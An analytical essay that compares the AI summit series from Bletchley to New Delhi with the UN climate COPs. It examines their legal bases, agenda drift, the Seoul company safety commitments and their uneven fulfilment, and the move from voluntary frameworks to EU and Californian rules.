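# The AI summits from Bletchley to Paris and the comparison with UN climate conferences

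## How the AI summits and the climate COPs are built

Governments have met at a series of international summits on artificial intelligence since November 2023. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park, South Korea and the United Kingdom ran the second from Seoul in 2024, and France held the third in Paris in February 2025. India followed in New Delhi in February 2026, and the next will take place in Geneva in 2027. The summits began with a narrow focus on the risks of advanced AI (many documents call it frontier AI), meaning systems that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day.

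Several people who followed the Paris summit compared the AI summits to the COPs, the yearly United Nations climate conferences. COP stands for Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the states that have joined the UN climate treaty. Perlo (2025) urged governments in *After Paris* to avoid the slow and disappointing course of the climate talks. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that France itself had presented its summit as AI's equivalent of the COP. The computer scientist Alistair Knott noted in *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, after a panel on the state of online information, that "these AI Summits are like the COP Summits".

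These writers compared the AI summits with the COPs on different grounds. Perlo was thinking of the COPs' record on emissions, Campos and Touzet of the size and breadth of the event, and Knott of a shared sense of emergency. None of them compared how the meetings are organised, and the two series have little in common in that respect.

### How a COP works

The climate conferences rest on a treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Governments adopted it in New York in May 1992 and opened it for signature at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro the next month. It entered into force in 1994. Article 7, in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, creates the Conference of the Parties (COP), makes it the treaty's highest body and requires a session every year unless the parties decide otherwise. Perlo mistakenly credits a declaration at the Rio summit with creating the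 COPs. The first COP took place in Berlin in 1995.

A state gets its seat at the climate COPs by joining the treaty, so no host can exclude it. The United Nations' *UN Climate Change Conferences* lists 198 parties, nearly every state in the world. Leaving takes a year's notice. The United States gave notice on 27 February 2026, and it remains a party until 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' formal record of the notice, *United States of America* (2026).

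Hosting normally rotates among the UN's five regional groups of member states. According to the UNFCCC's *How COPs are organized*, the countries in a region agree on who will offer to host, and the COP then accepts the offer. If no country offers, the meeting goes to Bonn, where the treaty's permanent secretariat is based. The country that presides does not always host. Fiji presided over COP23, but the delegates met in Bonn. When COP25 could not go ahead in Chile, it moved to Madrid at short notice, with Chile still presiding.

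The secretariat's staff are UN civil servants who may not take instructions from any government. They draft the agenda with the COP's president, usually a minister from the host country. Under the draft rules in the UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996), the agenda covers items that arise from the treaty, items that earlier sessions called for, and any item that a party proposes in time. Unfinished business carries over automatically to the next session unless the parties decide otherwise. Two permanent subsidiary bodies, open to all parties, meet twice a year and prepare most of the decisions. A host can therefore set the tone of a COP and push for a particular result, but it has limited control over the agenda.

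### Why the COPs decide by consensus

Most environmental treaties let their members vote as a last resort. The climate treaty's members never agreed on such a rule, and Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, traces the failure to the months before the first COP. The secretariat's draft rules, modelled on those of earlier treaties, let a two-thirds majority settle a matter once all efforts at consensus had failed. Members of the oil exporters' cartel OPEC, chiefly Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, objected. They wanted to require consensus for every substantive decision, which would let them block a stronger agreement on emissions. American lobbyists with ties to fossil fuel interests advised them.

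Disagreement over financial decisions complicated the dispute. Donor countries, especially the United States and France, wanted these decisions made by consensus, while developing countries wanted a vote, which they would have won. OPEC then proposed a three-quarters majority for all decisions, including financial ones, which developing countries liked but donors could not accept. Because the treaty required the parties to adopt their procedures by consensus, any of these groups could block the whole set.

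The deadlock has lasted three decades. At each session the parties agree to apply the draft rules except rule 42, on voting, which remains in square brackets to show that it has not been agreed. Without a voting rule, the parties decide by consensus. A few matters can go to a vote, including elections, appeals against a chair's ruling and, with a three-quarters majority, amendments to the treaty. In practice the parties avoid voting even on these matters. When they had to choose a city for the secretariat in 1995, they held three rounds of what amounted to a secret ballot, which the chair insisted on calling an "informal confidential survey".

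Consensus also requires less than unanimity. The UNFCCC's (2025) guide for session chairs describes it as general agreement without a vote or formal objection. A government may dislike a text, record its reservations and still let it pass. How much weight an objection carries has depended on the chair. At Copenhagen in 2009, six countries openly opposed the main agreement and prevented its adoption. A year later in Cancún, the COP president, Patricia Espinosa, overruled Bolivia, saying that a single delegation had no right of veto. The parties adopted the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement by consensus, but Depledge also points to countless decisions that a few objections weakened, delayed or blocked.

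### The first three AI summits

The British government held the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 without an underlying treaty, and it chose the subject and the guests. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including the United Kingdom, the United States and China, as well as the European Union. (Other totals count the EU as a country or leave out the host.) Leading AI companies, academics and civil society groups also took part. In the declaration, the governments recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and they agreed to meet again in 2024. On the second day, a smaller group of leaders agreed a further statement on safety testing. According to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), South Korea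 would co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France would host the next in-person summit.

Mostly the same governments took part in the Seoul summit, where ministers met on one day and leaders met online. The summit produced a Seoul Declaration, which China did not join, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies promised to publish and follow safety frameworks. In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues count 16 signatories to the commitments, of which only one, the developer Zhipu AI, was Chinese.

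France and India co-chaired the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was far larger than the earlier summits, with participants from more than 100 countries and a much wider programme. The main document was a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The list of signatories on the Canadian Prime Minister's website includes 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. China and India signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

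| | Climate COPs | AI summits, Bletchley to Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A treaty, in force since 1994 | None; the host's invitation |
| Membership | 198 parties, each with a seat by right | Whoever the host invites |
| Agenda | Secretariat and president draft it, any party can propose items, the parties adopt it | The host decides |
| Decision rule | Consensus, so a formal objection can stop a decision | No formal rule; each government chooses whether to sign |
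| Secretariat | Permanent, in Bonn | None; the host's officials do the work |
| Companies | May attend through observer organisations, with no part in decisions | Take part by invitation and sign commitments of their own |

The row on decisions probably matters most. When the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign in Paris, the statement appeared without their names. At a COP, a formal objection by either country could have stopped the text.

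AI summit hosts still have to bargain. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so a text on advanced AI matters much less if the United States doesn't sign it, and a host who wants that signature has a reason to soften the wording beforehand. To negotiators, this can feel much like the consensus rule, but it gives leverage to a few governments with large AI industries, whereas any of the 198 parties can object at a COP.

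The two series also treat companies in nearly opposite ways. Before the first COP, lobbyists passed notes to the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations so openly that the chair, Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, barred anyone without a government badge from the floor. At the AI summit in Seoul, the companies' own promises were the main result. Relying on such promises is sensible enough when a handful of firms build the systems under discussion, but it means that much of what the series has produced depends on businesses that no summit can compel.

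### Meetings first, an institution perhaps later

Governments usually create an organisation by treaty, and its secretariat then calls the meetings. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo written shortly before the Paris summit, uses the UNFCCC as an example of that order. It says the AI series could follow a "reverse" path, in which a formal structure grows out of existing meetings.

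Starting with meetings let the United Kingdom bring American and Chinese ministers together without years of treaty negotiation, and it gave each host a strong incentive to make its own summit a success. It also creates problems later. Nobody has a standing duty to check whether participants kept the previous summit's promises, the guest list and the subject can change from one meeting to the next, and governments that eventually want a secretariat will have to negotiate one among a larger group with more varied interests. Velasco and colleagues also warn that formal rules could drive away the heads of government whose attention made the early summits work. They think political will matters more than any particular design.

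The memo proposes a compromise. A small core team would stay in place from summit to summit, and the past, present and future hosts would plan together. Countries would bid to host, with rotation between regions where possible, an arrangement taken directly from the COPs. Unlike the COPs, which have open membership, the work on advanced AI would have a core group chosen by criteria such as national AI capability. The memo names 16 likely members, including China, the United States and the EU. Henry de Zoete, one of its lead authors, led the British government's work on Bletchley and helped negotiate Seoul. The memo is therefore well informed about how the improvised system ran, but its favourable assessment of the first two summits is partly his assessment of his own work.

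It is hard to judge how fragile this arrangement is. The Paris statement listed several other upcoming AI meetings, in Kigali and elsewhere, but no next summit in the series, though India still held one. The series has continued so far because one government after another has wanted to host, whereas a COP does not depend on a government volunteering.

### Three predictions and how to test them

People who compare the AI summits with the climate COPs tend to expect that the AI summits will drift away from safety, produce weak commitments, or leave behind institutions that outlast the meetings. The comparison supports a prediction only if the cause at work in the COPs is also at work in the AI summits. Both series have grown, for example, but this is evidence of where the AI summits are heading only if growth has the same causes and effects in each. Where the causes differ, the prediction may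 still come true, but the climate talks would be a bad guide to when it will happen or what might prevent it.

Agenda drift is the movement of a summit series from its first subject to a much wider range. The COPs' procedures encourage it, since any party can propose an item and unfinished business returns to later agendas. AI summits have no such procedures. The host leads in setting the agenda, and Velasco and colleagues observe that each summit's focus has largely followed the host's national priorities. It is unclear whether the subject widened because more countries came, each with its own concerns, or because France wanted a different summit from the British one. If more countries were the cause, the COPs face the same pressure. If it was France's choice, a later host could reverse it.

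Weak commitments in the climate talks have at least two possible causes, which need to be checked separately. One is the consensus rule. The AI summits have no such rule, although the wish for American and Chinese signatures may have a similar effect. The other is pledge and review, in which each participant sets its own target and reports on it, with no penalty for missing it. The companies' promises at Seoul look much like this. A voting rule might strengthen the COPs, but it would not strengthen a summit where governments and companies are free not to sign.

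The case for lasting institutions is the hardest to carry over from the COPs to the AI summits, because the climate treaty came first and sustains both the secretariat and the yearly meetings. The AI summits have no equivalent treaty, but they have encouraged governments to set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, and to commission a regular scientific report on AI risks. Whether the institutes and the report last depends on their having money, staff and a mandate that do not rely on the next host's enthusiasm.

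## The view that a growing series drifts away from safety

People who expect agenda drift usually argue that a small summit can keep to one subject because the host has invited governments that care about it. Once the summit succeeds, more governments want to come, and most of them have other priorities. A country without a leading AI company has little influence over how such companies test their models, but it has an obvious interest in cheap computing power, jobs and software that works in its own languages. Each host also wants a summit that voters and investors at home will count as a success. On this view, the agenda gains new subjects and loses few old ones, so the original subject gets less time even if nobody argues against it.

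### The warnings before Paris

Analysts gave this warning before the Paris summit. One of the earliest examples is *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, which Brookings, a Washington think tank, published before the American election of November 2024. The paper noted that the Seoul summit had already added innovation and inclusivity to safety, though with few next steps for either. It argued that whether the process could stay focused on safety would "be key to its success". It also predicted that the election would matter a great deal, since nobody knew how a second Trump administration would view the summits.

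By January 2025, Dennis and colleagues, of the research group GovAI, had seen the outline of the French programme. France had invited about 90 countries and planned five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was part of the trust track. Dennis and colleagues thought the wider scope might bring in emerging AI powers such as India, but also risked "diluting the original focus on AI safety" and distracting from earlier promises. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, in their memo from the same weeks, proposed a separate track for advanced AI alongside a broader one.

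The GovAI warning and the Brookings article were both right about Paris. The GovAI warning was based partly on a published plan, so the Brookings article is better evidence of foresight.

### What changed between the Bletchley and Paris texts

The differences between the Bletchley Declaration and the Paris statement are easiest to see when the two texts are read side by side. The UK government publishes the declaration, and the statement is on the Canadian Prime Minister's website.

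| | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Paris statement (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | A substantial risk, with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | No mention |
| Loss of control | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | No mention |
| Developers of advanced AI | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing | No specific duty |
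| Research | A network for research on the safety of advanced AI | Observatories on AI's energy use and its effects on jobs |
| Digital divides | Part of one paragraph, about halfway through | The first of six priorities |

The table makes Bletchley look narrower than it was. Governments there also mentioned housing, bias, privacy, food security and biodiversity, and they welcomed help for developing countries that want to build up their own AI capacity. Paris turned development from a minor subject into a central one. It also dropped the specific dangers, though it could have added subjects without doing so. The signatories kept the words "safe, secure and trustworthy" and promised to keep working on risks to the reliability of information. They commended the first two summits for advancing cooperation on safety but only noted the voluntary commitments made there, which in diplomatic language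 doesn't imply support.

The event had changed just as much. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the British government had capped Bletchley at 100 people, while France brought in more than 1,000 and held around 100 side events. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and attract investment, and France announced commitments worth more than €109 billion.

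The International AI Safety Report, commissioned at the Bletchley summit, came out a week before the Paris summit, where the organisers gave it a side event. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, a hostile account from a publication on AI policy, said the report had been pushed into a back room, and recalled that the summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed existential risks as "science fiction". Campos and Touzet pointed out in their commentary for RUSI that the official programme also had no slot for companies to report on the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. Safety was still discussed in Paris. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the report, spoke at many side events, including several on loss of human control, but the leaders were mostly elsewhere.

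The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign the statement, for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". American officials reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Only the British objected that the statement neglected the summits' original subject. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "the AI future will not be won by handwringing about safety", so a text closer to Bletchley's might have satisfied the British but not the Americans. Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, noted that Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines had also joined the Bletchley Declaration but not the Paris statement. The wider agenda attracted many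 new signatories, but six of the Bletchley signatories did not sign.

### New Delhi

India went further in February 2026. Its officials organised the summit around seven working groups, which they called chakras, on subjects such as human capital, resilience and economic development. One of the lead organisers, Abhishek Singh, described three goals in Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, published the week before. Countries would discuss how to use AI to empower people and promote innovation, India would present itself as a global provider of AI services, and poorer countries would get better access to computing power, data and algorithms.

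The summit was also larger than earlier ones. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance at 300,000 and calls the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, said opening the summit to the public was a deliberate effort to democratise it.

Singh disagreed that the agenda lacked focus, calling it "quite wide and comprehensive". He said that the conversation had moved on from Bletchley and that the risks were real, but "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". That is a fair answer to anyone who expected a catastrophe by 2026, but a weaker guide to later systems, because the models keep getting more capable. According to Transformer, Anthropic and OpenAI had warned the week before that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

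Still, safety was more prominent in New Delhi than in Paris. Brazil and Japan co-chaired a working group on safe and trusted AI, which planned a shared set of tools for testing AI systems and a global governance framework, but gave few details. Bengio presented the new edition of the safety report. The United States signed the final declaration, which was mainly about spreading the use of AI. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, worried about dilution and thought an event with seven themes should push one or two of them.

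### The same growth at the COPs

The first COP, held in Berlin, was modest by later standards, with delegates from 117 parties and 53 observer states. For many of them, the central issue was what the Earth Negotiations Bulletin summarised as the "adequacy of commitments". The delegates agreed to start talks on strengthening industrialised countries' commitments for the period after 2000.

McSweeney's *How delegations at COP climate summits have changed over time* (2021) put average attendance at the first ten COPs at around 5,000. COP21 in Paris drew 30,372 people and COP28 in Dubai more than 80,000. For COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP31?* (2026) counted 92,934 registrations, provisionally a record. The secretariat's final count, which includes only people who collected a badge, is usually lower. For COP30, Carbon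 Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP30?* (2025) reported 56,118 registrations and a final attendance of 42,618. New Delhi's 300,000 is less comparable to these figures than to the 221,326 people who visited Antalya's public Green Zone in six days, according to TRT Haber's *COP31 rekora gidiyor*.

The number of subjects grew too. Alongside mitigation (cutting emissions), the parties now negotiate over adaptation to a warmer climate, finance for poorer countries, and loss and damage (the harm that adaptation cannot prevent). *What's on the Agenda?*, a study of every COP agenda since 1995, found that the volume of work had risen steadily, even when the parties were not negotiating new rules. The range of issues widened most clearly after 2007. *Quo Vadis COP?* (Müller, Allan and colleagues, 2021) found that sessions with more party delegates also had more agenda items.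 This fits the drift argument, but longer agendas could instead be the cause of larger delegations, since a government facing twenty parallel meetings has good reason to send more people.

One finding from the agenda database does not fit the drift argument well. The ten most common issues have stayed fairly stable, and mitigation, the original subject of the COPs, is still at the top along with transparency, which covers how countries report on their progress. The problem may be more in what the parties discussed under mitigation. About half of the mitigation items concerned carbon markets and forests, which perhaps left too little attention for industrial emissions. If so, the COPs neglected the core of their original subject even though it stayed on the agenda for thirty years.

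At COP31 artificial intelligence became one of the added subjects. On 16 November the Turkish presidency and the ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, launched a pledge to power AI with cleaner energy, manage it responsibly across its life cycle, report its environmental impact and fund its use for climate action. Governments, companies and other organisations can sign. The aims of COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* are voluntary and "create no new obligations". Signatories will take stock of progress at each COP until 2030, and the AI summits are among the forums that support the review. By that morning the pledge had 80 endorsements and 271 individual commitments, while negotiators remained deadlocked on finance, fossil fuels and adaptation, according to a UN News report on allAfrica (2026).

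The pledge shows how a host can announce progress on a new subject in a week when the old ones are stuck. It would be unfair to blame the pledge for the deadlock, since different people work on each.

### The case for a broad agenda

Some observers welcomed the change of focus. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued that fears of human extinction had distracted governments from dangers that AI models already pose, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, disinformation and cyberattacks. He wanted governments to keep testing models for these dangers and approved when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. But the Paris statement left out most of these dangers as well as loss of control. It mentioned disinformation but omitted cybersecurity and biotechnology,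 which the Bletchley Declaration had singled out.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, objects to the series on different grounds. In its view, the early summits focused on a narrow set of future risks and offered much less on labour, competition and children's safety online. It also doubts that the wider agendas fixed this, because they bend "to the will of individual state and corporate actors", and the second day of each summit has gone to closed meetings between governments and industry. If that is right, who chooses the subjects matters more than how many there are. France's broad public-interest theme seemed to suit AI Now, but the institute thought Macron's promotion of French companies overshadowed it.

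Bletchley mostly left out countries in the global south. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, told Transformer that mainstream discussion of AI safety had not adequately included expertise and realities from the global south. Adams and partner organisations planned to launch a research network on AI safety for those countries at the New Delhi summit, which suggests that inviting more countries can add people to the safety debate as well as subjects to the agenda. The United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, has argued more generally that concentrating AI in a few countries and companies risks a world of "haves" and "have-nots".

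The climate talks strengthen this reply. Poorer countries brought adaptation and loss and damage to the COPs to get help with floods, droughts and rising seas that they had done little to cause, not to distract from the original subject. *Post Paris agreement negotiations* (2024) found progress in COP decisions on 29 issues, including gender, adaptation, and loss and damage, while the parties acknowledged 18 others without fully addressing them and ignored 16. The parties were willing to create new frameworks for discussion but not to increase funding significantly, so the added subjects fared much as the original one did. The countries that raised them are also still interested in the science. At COP31, vulnerable nations were the ones pushing for the next IPCC assessment of climate science to be ready by 2028.

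Lucia Velasco has a practical reservation about including everyone in every discussion, because she doubts that a leading AI power has any incentive to discuss national security, or signs of rogue behaviour in its newest model, with a country that has no comparable technology. This is a good reason to hold some conversations among fewer countries, but it does not justify keeping the other subjects off the programme.

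### Whether size or the host changed the subject

A COP's negotiated agenda grows as parties propose new items and earlier sessions leave business unfinished, while the rest of the event grows because hosts, companies and campaigners want an audience. Oxford Climate Policy's *Good COP bad COP time to reform COP* counts only 20,204 party negotiators among the 83,884 people on site at COP28. Turkey registered more than 14,000 "host country guests" for COP31, compared with about 1,000 at COP30 in Brazil.

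The AI summits have no equivalent of the negotiated agenda at UN climate conferences. Their growth resembles that of the conferences' pavilions and pledges, over which the host has far more control.

The history of the summits also counts against size as the main cause. Seoul widened the agenda with roughly the same governments as Bletchley. New Delhi was far larger than Paris but gave safety somewhat more attention. France chose both the long guest list and the new subject for the Paris summit, so it is hard to treat one as the cause of the other.

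The new American government does not explain the French choice either, because the name "AI Action Summit" was already in use before the November 2024 election. Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, described a preparatory working group that met for seven months and took "a broad lens", so it must have started by the summer of 2024. Donald Trump's victory is probably why the United States did not sign the summit statement, and it probably made it easier for others to play down risk, but the plan predated it. Singh, who co-chaired the working group for India, went on to help organise the New Delhi summit, so Paris and New Delhi are not two independent cases of a host drifting away from safety.

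A better version of the drift argument depends on who is likely to host. According to Transformer, only the United States and China can build the most advanced models. Almost any other host has more to gain from investment, access and prestige than from a technical discussion of other countries' systems. That would push successive summits away from safety, even without the COPs' procedures. A single government can resist this tendency, though, a freedom that a COP president does not have. The researcher Benito Müller thinks that the COPs have become too big to be effective, but Inside Climate News' *‘COP Fatigue’* explains that only the member states can reform them, and most seem content with things as they are.

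The Geneva summit in 2027 will help test whether growth pulls the series away from safety. If Switzerland invites as many countries as France did and still puts advanced AI first, size was not the obstacle. If it manages this only by cutting the guest list, the people who warned about growth will have a stronger case than the record so far gives them. Switzerland might also try to narrow the agenda, only for other governments to insist successfully on keeping development and access in it. The AI summits would then have acquired, without a treaty, something like the pressure that keeps items on a COP agenda. A serious accident before the summit would make any of these outcomes harder to interpret, since it could push almost any host back to safety.

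## The view that the summits will repeat the COPs' weak commitments

A summit could put safety first and still achieve little if governments and companies ignore the promises they make there. People who expect this usually point to the climate talks. On the eve of the Paris summit, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Axios that international cooperation on AI seemed very hard to achieve: "just look at climate" (*Paris AI summit forecast*). Perlo makes the argument in much more detail.

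### Perlo's reading of the climate record

Perlo begins with the first COP in 1995, where delegates decided to act even though scientists did not yet agree as firmly as they would by 2001 that humans were warming the planet. Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, said that countries must not "close their eyes". Two years later governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set legally binding emission targets for industrialised countries. China, as a developing country, had no target, and American politicians objected that the treaty would handicap their economy while China burned coal freely. The United States never ratified it. The Copenhagen conference of 2009 ended with a non-binding declaration, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 let each state choose its own target.

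Perlo concludes that AI negotiators must not repeat the COPs' course. He wants governments to start serious talks on binding, enforceable agreements at the next summit, and to draft text they can use once the risks become concrete.

In February 2025 he wrongly wrote that the Paris conference had taken place "just over eight years ago". It took place in December 2015, more than nine years earlier, though the error doesn't affect his argument. He may have been counting from November 2016, when the agreement came into force.

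Kyoto is a bigger problem for Perlo's argument, because it was both early and binding, roughly what he recommends for AI. He writes that many countries missed their Kyoto targets. *The structure of the climate debate* (2016) gives more weight to the key countries that never joined, and says that others met their commitments. *Environmental and economic effectiveness of the Kyoto Protocol* also reports some reduction in emissions among the countries with targets, at a cost to their economies. Binding terms seem to have had some effect on the states that accepted them, but they did not constrain the United States, which never ratified the protocol. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if either the United States or China refused to ratify it.

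The Paris Agreement addressed the problem of participation by requiring less of countries. After twenty years of failed attempts at a lasting treaty with binding targets, governments switched to pledge and review. Each country must still have a climate policy, but it can leave the agreement without sanction.

### What companies promised at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are also a form of pledge and review. They began in May 2024 with 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, and had 20 by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's updated page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

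The companies promised to assess the risks of their most capable models throughout development and before release. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. If they could not bring the risk back below the threshold, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also agreed to give staff and resources to this work, and to be reasonably open with outsiders about it. Companies that had not yet published a safety framework would publish one by the Paris summit.

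The Paris deadline passed with several frameworks missing and others in dispute. Nine days after the summit opened, the Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that most of the original 16 companies, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the commitment. By May 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025).

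The number had not risen by the end of the year. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tracker run by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed six signatories with no framework: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as failures, which brings the total to eight of the 20 signatories.

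METR does not list Meta or xAI among the companies missing a framework, although the Midas Project had faulted both. Publishing a framework is easier than meeting the whole commitment, and the frameworks vary in what they promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores were low. They say this may be natural in such a young field, but they found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had done what it promised.

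Four developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024, before the Seoul summit, Politico found that three of them had not yet given the British institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When the magazine asked the British technology ministry whether it would make commitments mandatory, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

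The AI summits' commitments may be even weaker than those of the Paris Agreement. Under that treaty, governments report their emissions to agreed standards and meet every year, which removes most of the uncertainty about what the others are doing. AI companies have no common reporting standard. They have made many pledges under the Seoul system, but there is very little review beyond what Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 have promised, which is to commission outside reviews of their own compliance.

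### What governments have signed since

Since Paris, the number of signatures on AI summit texts has depended heavily on what the texts require of signatories. The United States, for example, gave up little by endorsing the New Delhi Declaration, which left safety measures voluntary.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron launched on 9 November 2026, is closer to Bletchley's subject. Six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Google and Meta had signed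 at Seoul.

Perlo would recognise the pattern, since governments faced a similar choice between Kyoto and Paris in the climate talks. But no single country could block the Paris Call. It is weak because its sponsors wanted leading companies to join and could not compel them, and some still did not join.

### Whether pledge and review has slowed warming

The best reply to Perlo is that voluntary pledges can change behaviour without enforcement. A government that has announced a target has to explain itself when it falls behind, and investors may start planning for the policies it has promised. Projections of warming by the end of the century have fallen since 2015, and supporters of the Paris Agreement take this as evidence that such pledges work.

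Estimates of the fall in projected warming differ. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) gives a starting range of 3–3.5°C. The programme's October 2026 report projects 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries deliver their pledges in full, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's *Historical Progress* shows a larger drop under current policies. Jiang and colleagues found a much smaller drop using a statistical model of population, income and carbon intensity (the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output), as the Royal Statistical Society's *Did the Paris Climate Agreement work?* explains. Their pre-Paris projection, in *Did the Paris Climate Agreement Work?*, was already fairly low.

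| Projected warming by 2100 | Around the Paris Agreement | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| UNEP | 3–3.5°C | 2.8°C on current policies; 2.6°C if countries meet their pledges |
| Climate Action Tracker, current policies | 3.6°C | 2.7°C |
| Jiang and colleagues, in the Royal Statistical Society explainer | 2.8°C | About 0.2°C lower |

The rows use different methods, so only the change within each row means much. Even that can mislead, because about a third of the improvement UNEP reported between 2024 and 2025 came from updated methods. The figure for pledges then rose from 2.3–2.5°C in the 2025 report to 2.6°C in 2026. The American withdrawal, which UNEP had expected to add about 0.1°C, probably accounts for part of the increase.

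Climate Analytics' *What has the Paris Agreement done for us?* credits the agreement with national reforms that otherwise would not have happened. *Reassessing the World's Climate Victories*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, replies that the older projections were too high and that forecasters have corrected an error and called it a policy success. This is a fair warning about projections, but it does not explain the faster fall in measured carbon intensity, which has averaged 3.1% a year since the agreement, compared with 1.1% before, according to the University of Washington's *The Paris Agreement is working but not well enough* (2025). Economic growth has offset much of the gain.

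It is harder to say what caused the change. UNEP acknowledges, in the summary that appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), that solar and wind power grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. UNEP also cites evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but many of those policies might exist without the agreement. *The G20 emission projections to 2030 improved since the Paris Agreement* (Nascimento, Kuramochi and Höhne, 2022) found only a slight improvement among the largest economies. The falls in the table, ranging from about 0.2°C to 0.9°C, reflect every cause, including cheap solar panels and better forecasting. None of these figures isolates the agreement's share, which is presumably smaller.

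Whatever that share is, the pledges remain far too small. Countries would cut emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035 if they carried out their current plans, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The least damaging path back to 1.5°C that UNEP still considers possible requires a 45% cut.

### From voluntary frameworks to law

AI offers a clearer case of a voluntary promise leading to firmer rules. In July 2025 the European Union completed a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to write a safety and security framework, much as they had promised at Seoul, and to report serious incidents. Signing is optional, but the Code is a way to comply with legal duties under the EU's AI Act. California went further that September with SB 53, a law that requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it,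 with fines of up to $1 million for a violation.

Companies had already drafted safety frameworks, so lawmakers could require something the industry had said was feasible. Stelling and colleagues describe a wider trend of new legislation building these frameworks into its reporting requirements. SB 53 became law 16 months after the Seoul summit, while the climate talks took two decades to get from the first COP in Berlin to the Paris Agreement.

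The Seoul summit deserves only some of the credit. Several companies had frameworks before they signed, and the EU had largely settled the AI Act by then. The summit probably spread the practice from a few developers to a dozen and gave it official standing. The laws also share a weakness with the promises, which is that companies can write their own thresholds. If a regulator can fine a company for crossing the thresholds it wrote, its lawyers have a good reason to keep them loose. Yoshua Bengio said at the time of the summit that voluntary commitments would need formal rules behind them. The new laws only partly meet that need, since they mostly enforce what each company has chosen to write.

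### COP31 and the American withdrawal

The 2026 UN climate conference, COP31, overran by two days and ended on 22 November without a cover decision, the main political text of a COP, for the first time since 2009. More than 130 parties, including the EU and many developing countries, refused a draft that did not mention moving away from fossil fuels, according to the European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). Russia and a group of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia had blocked any mention of it.

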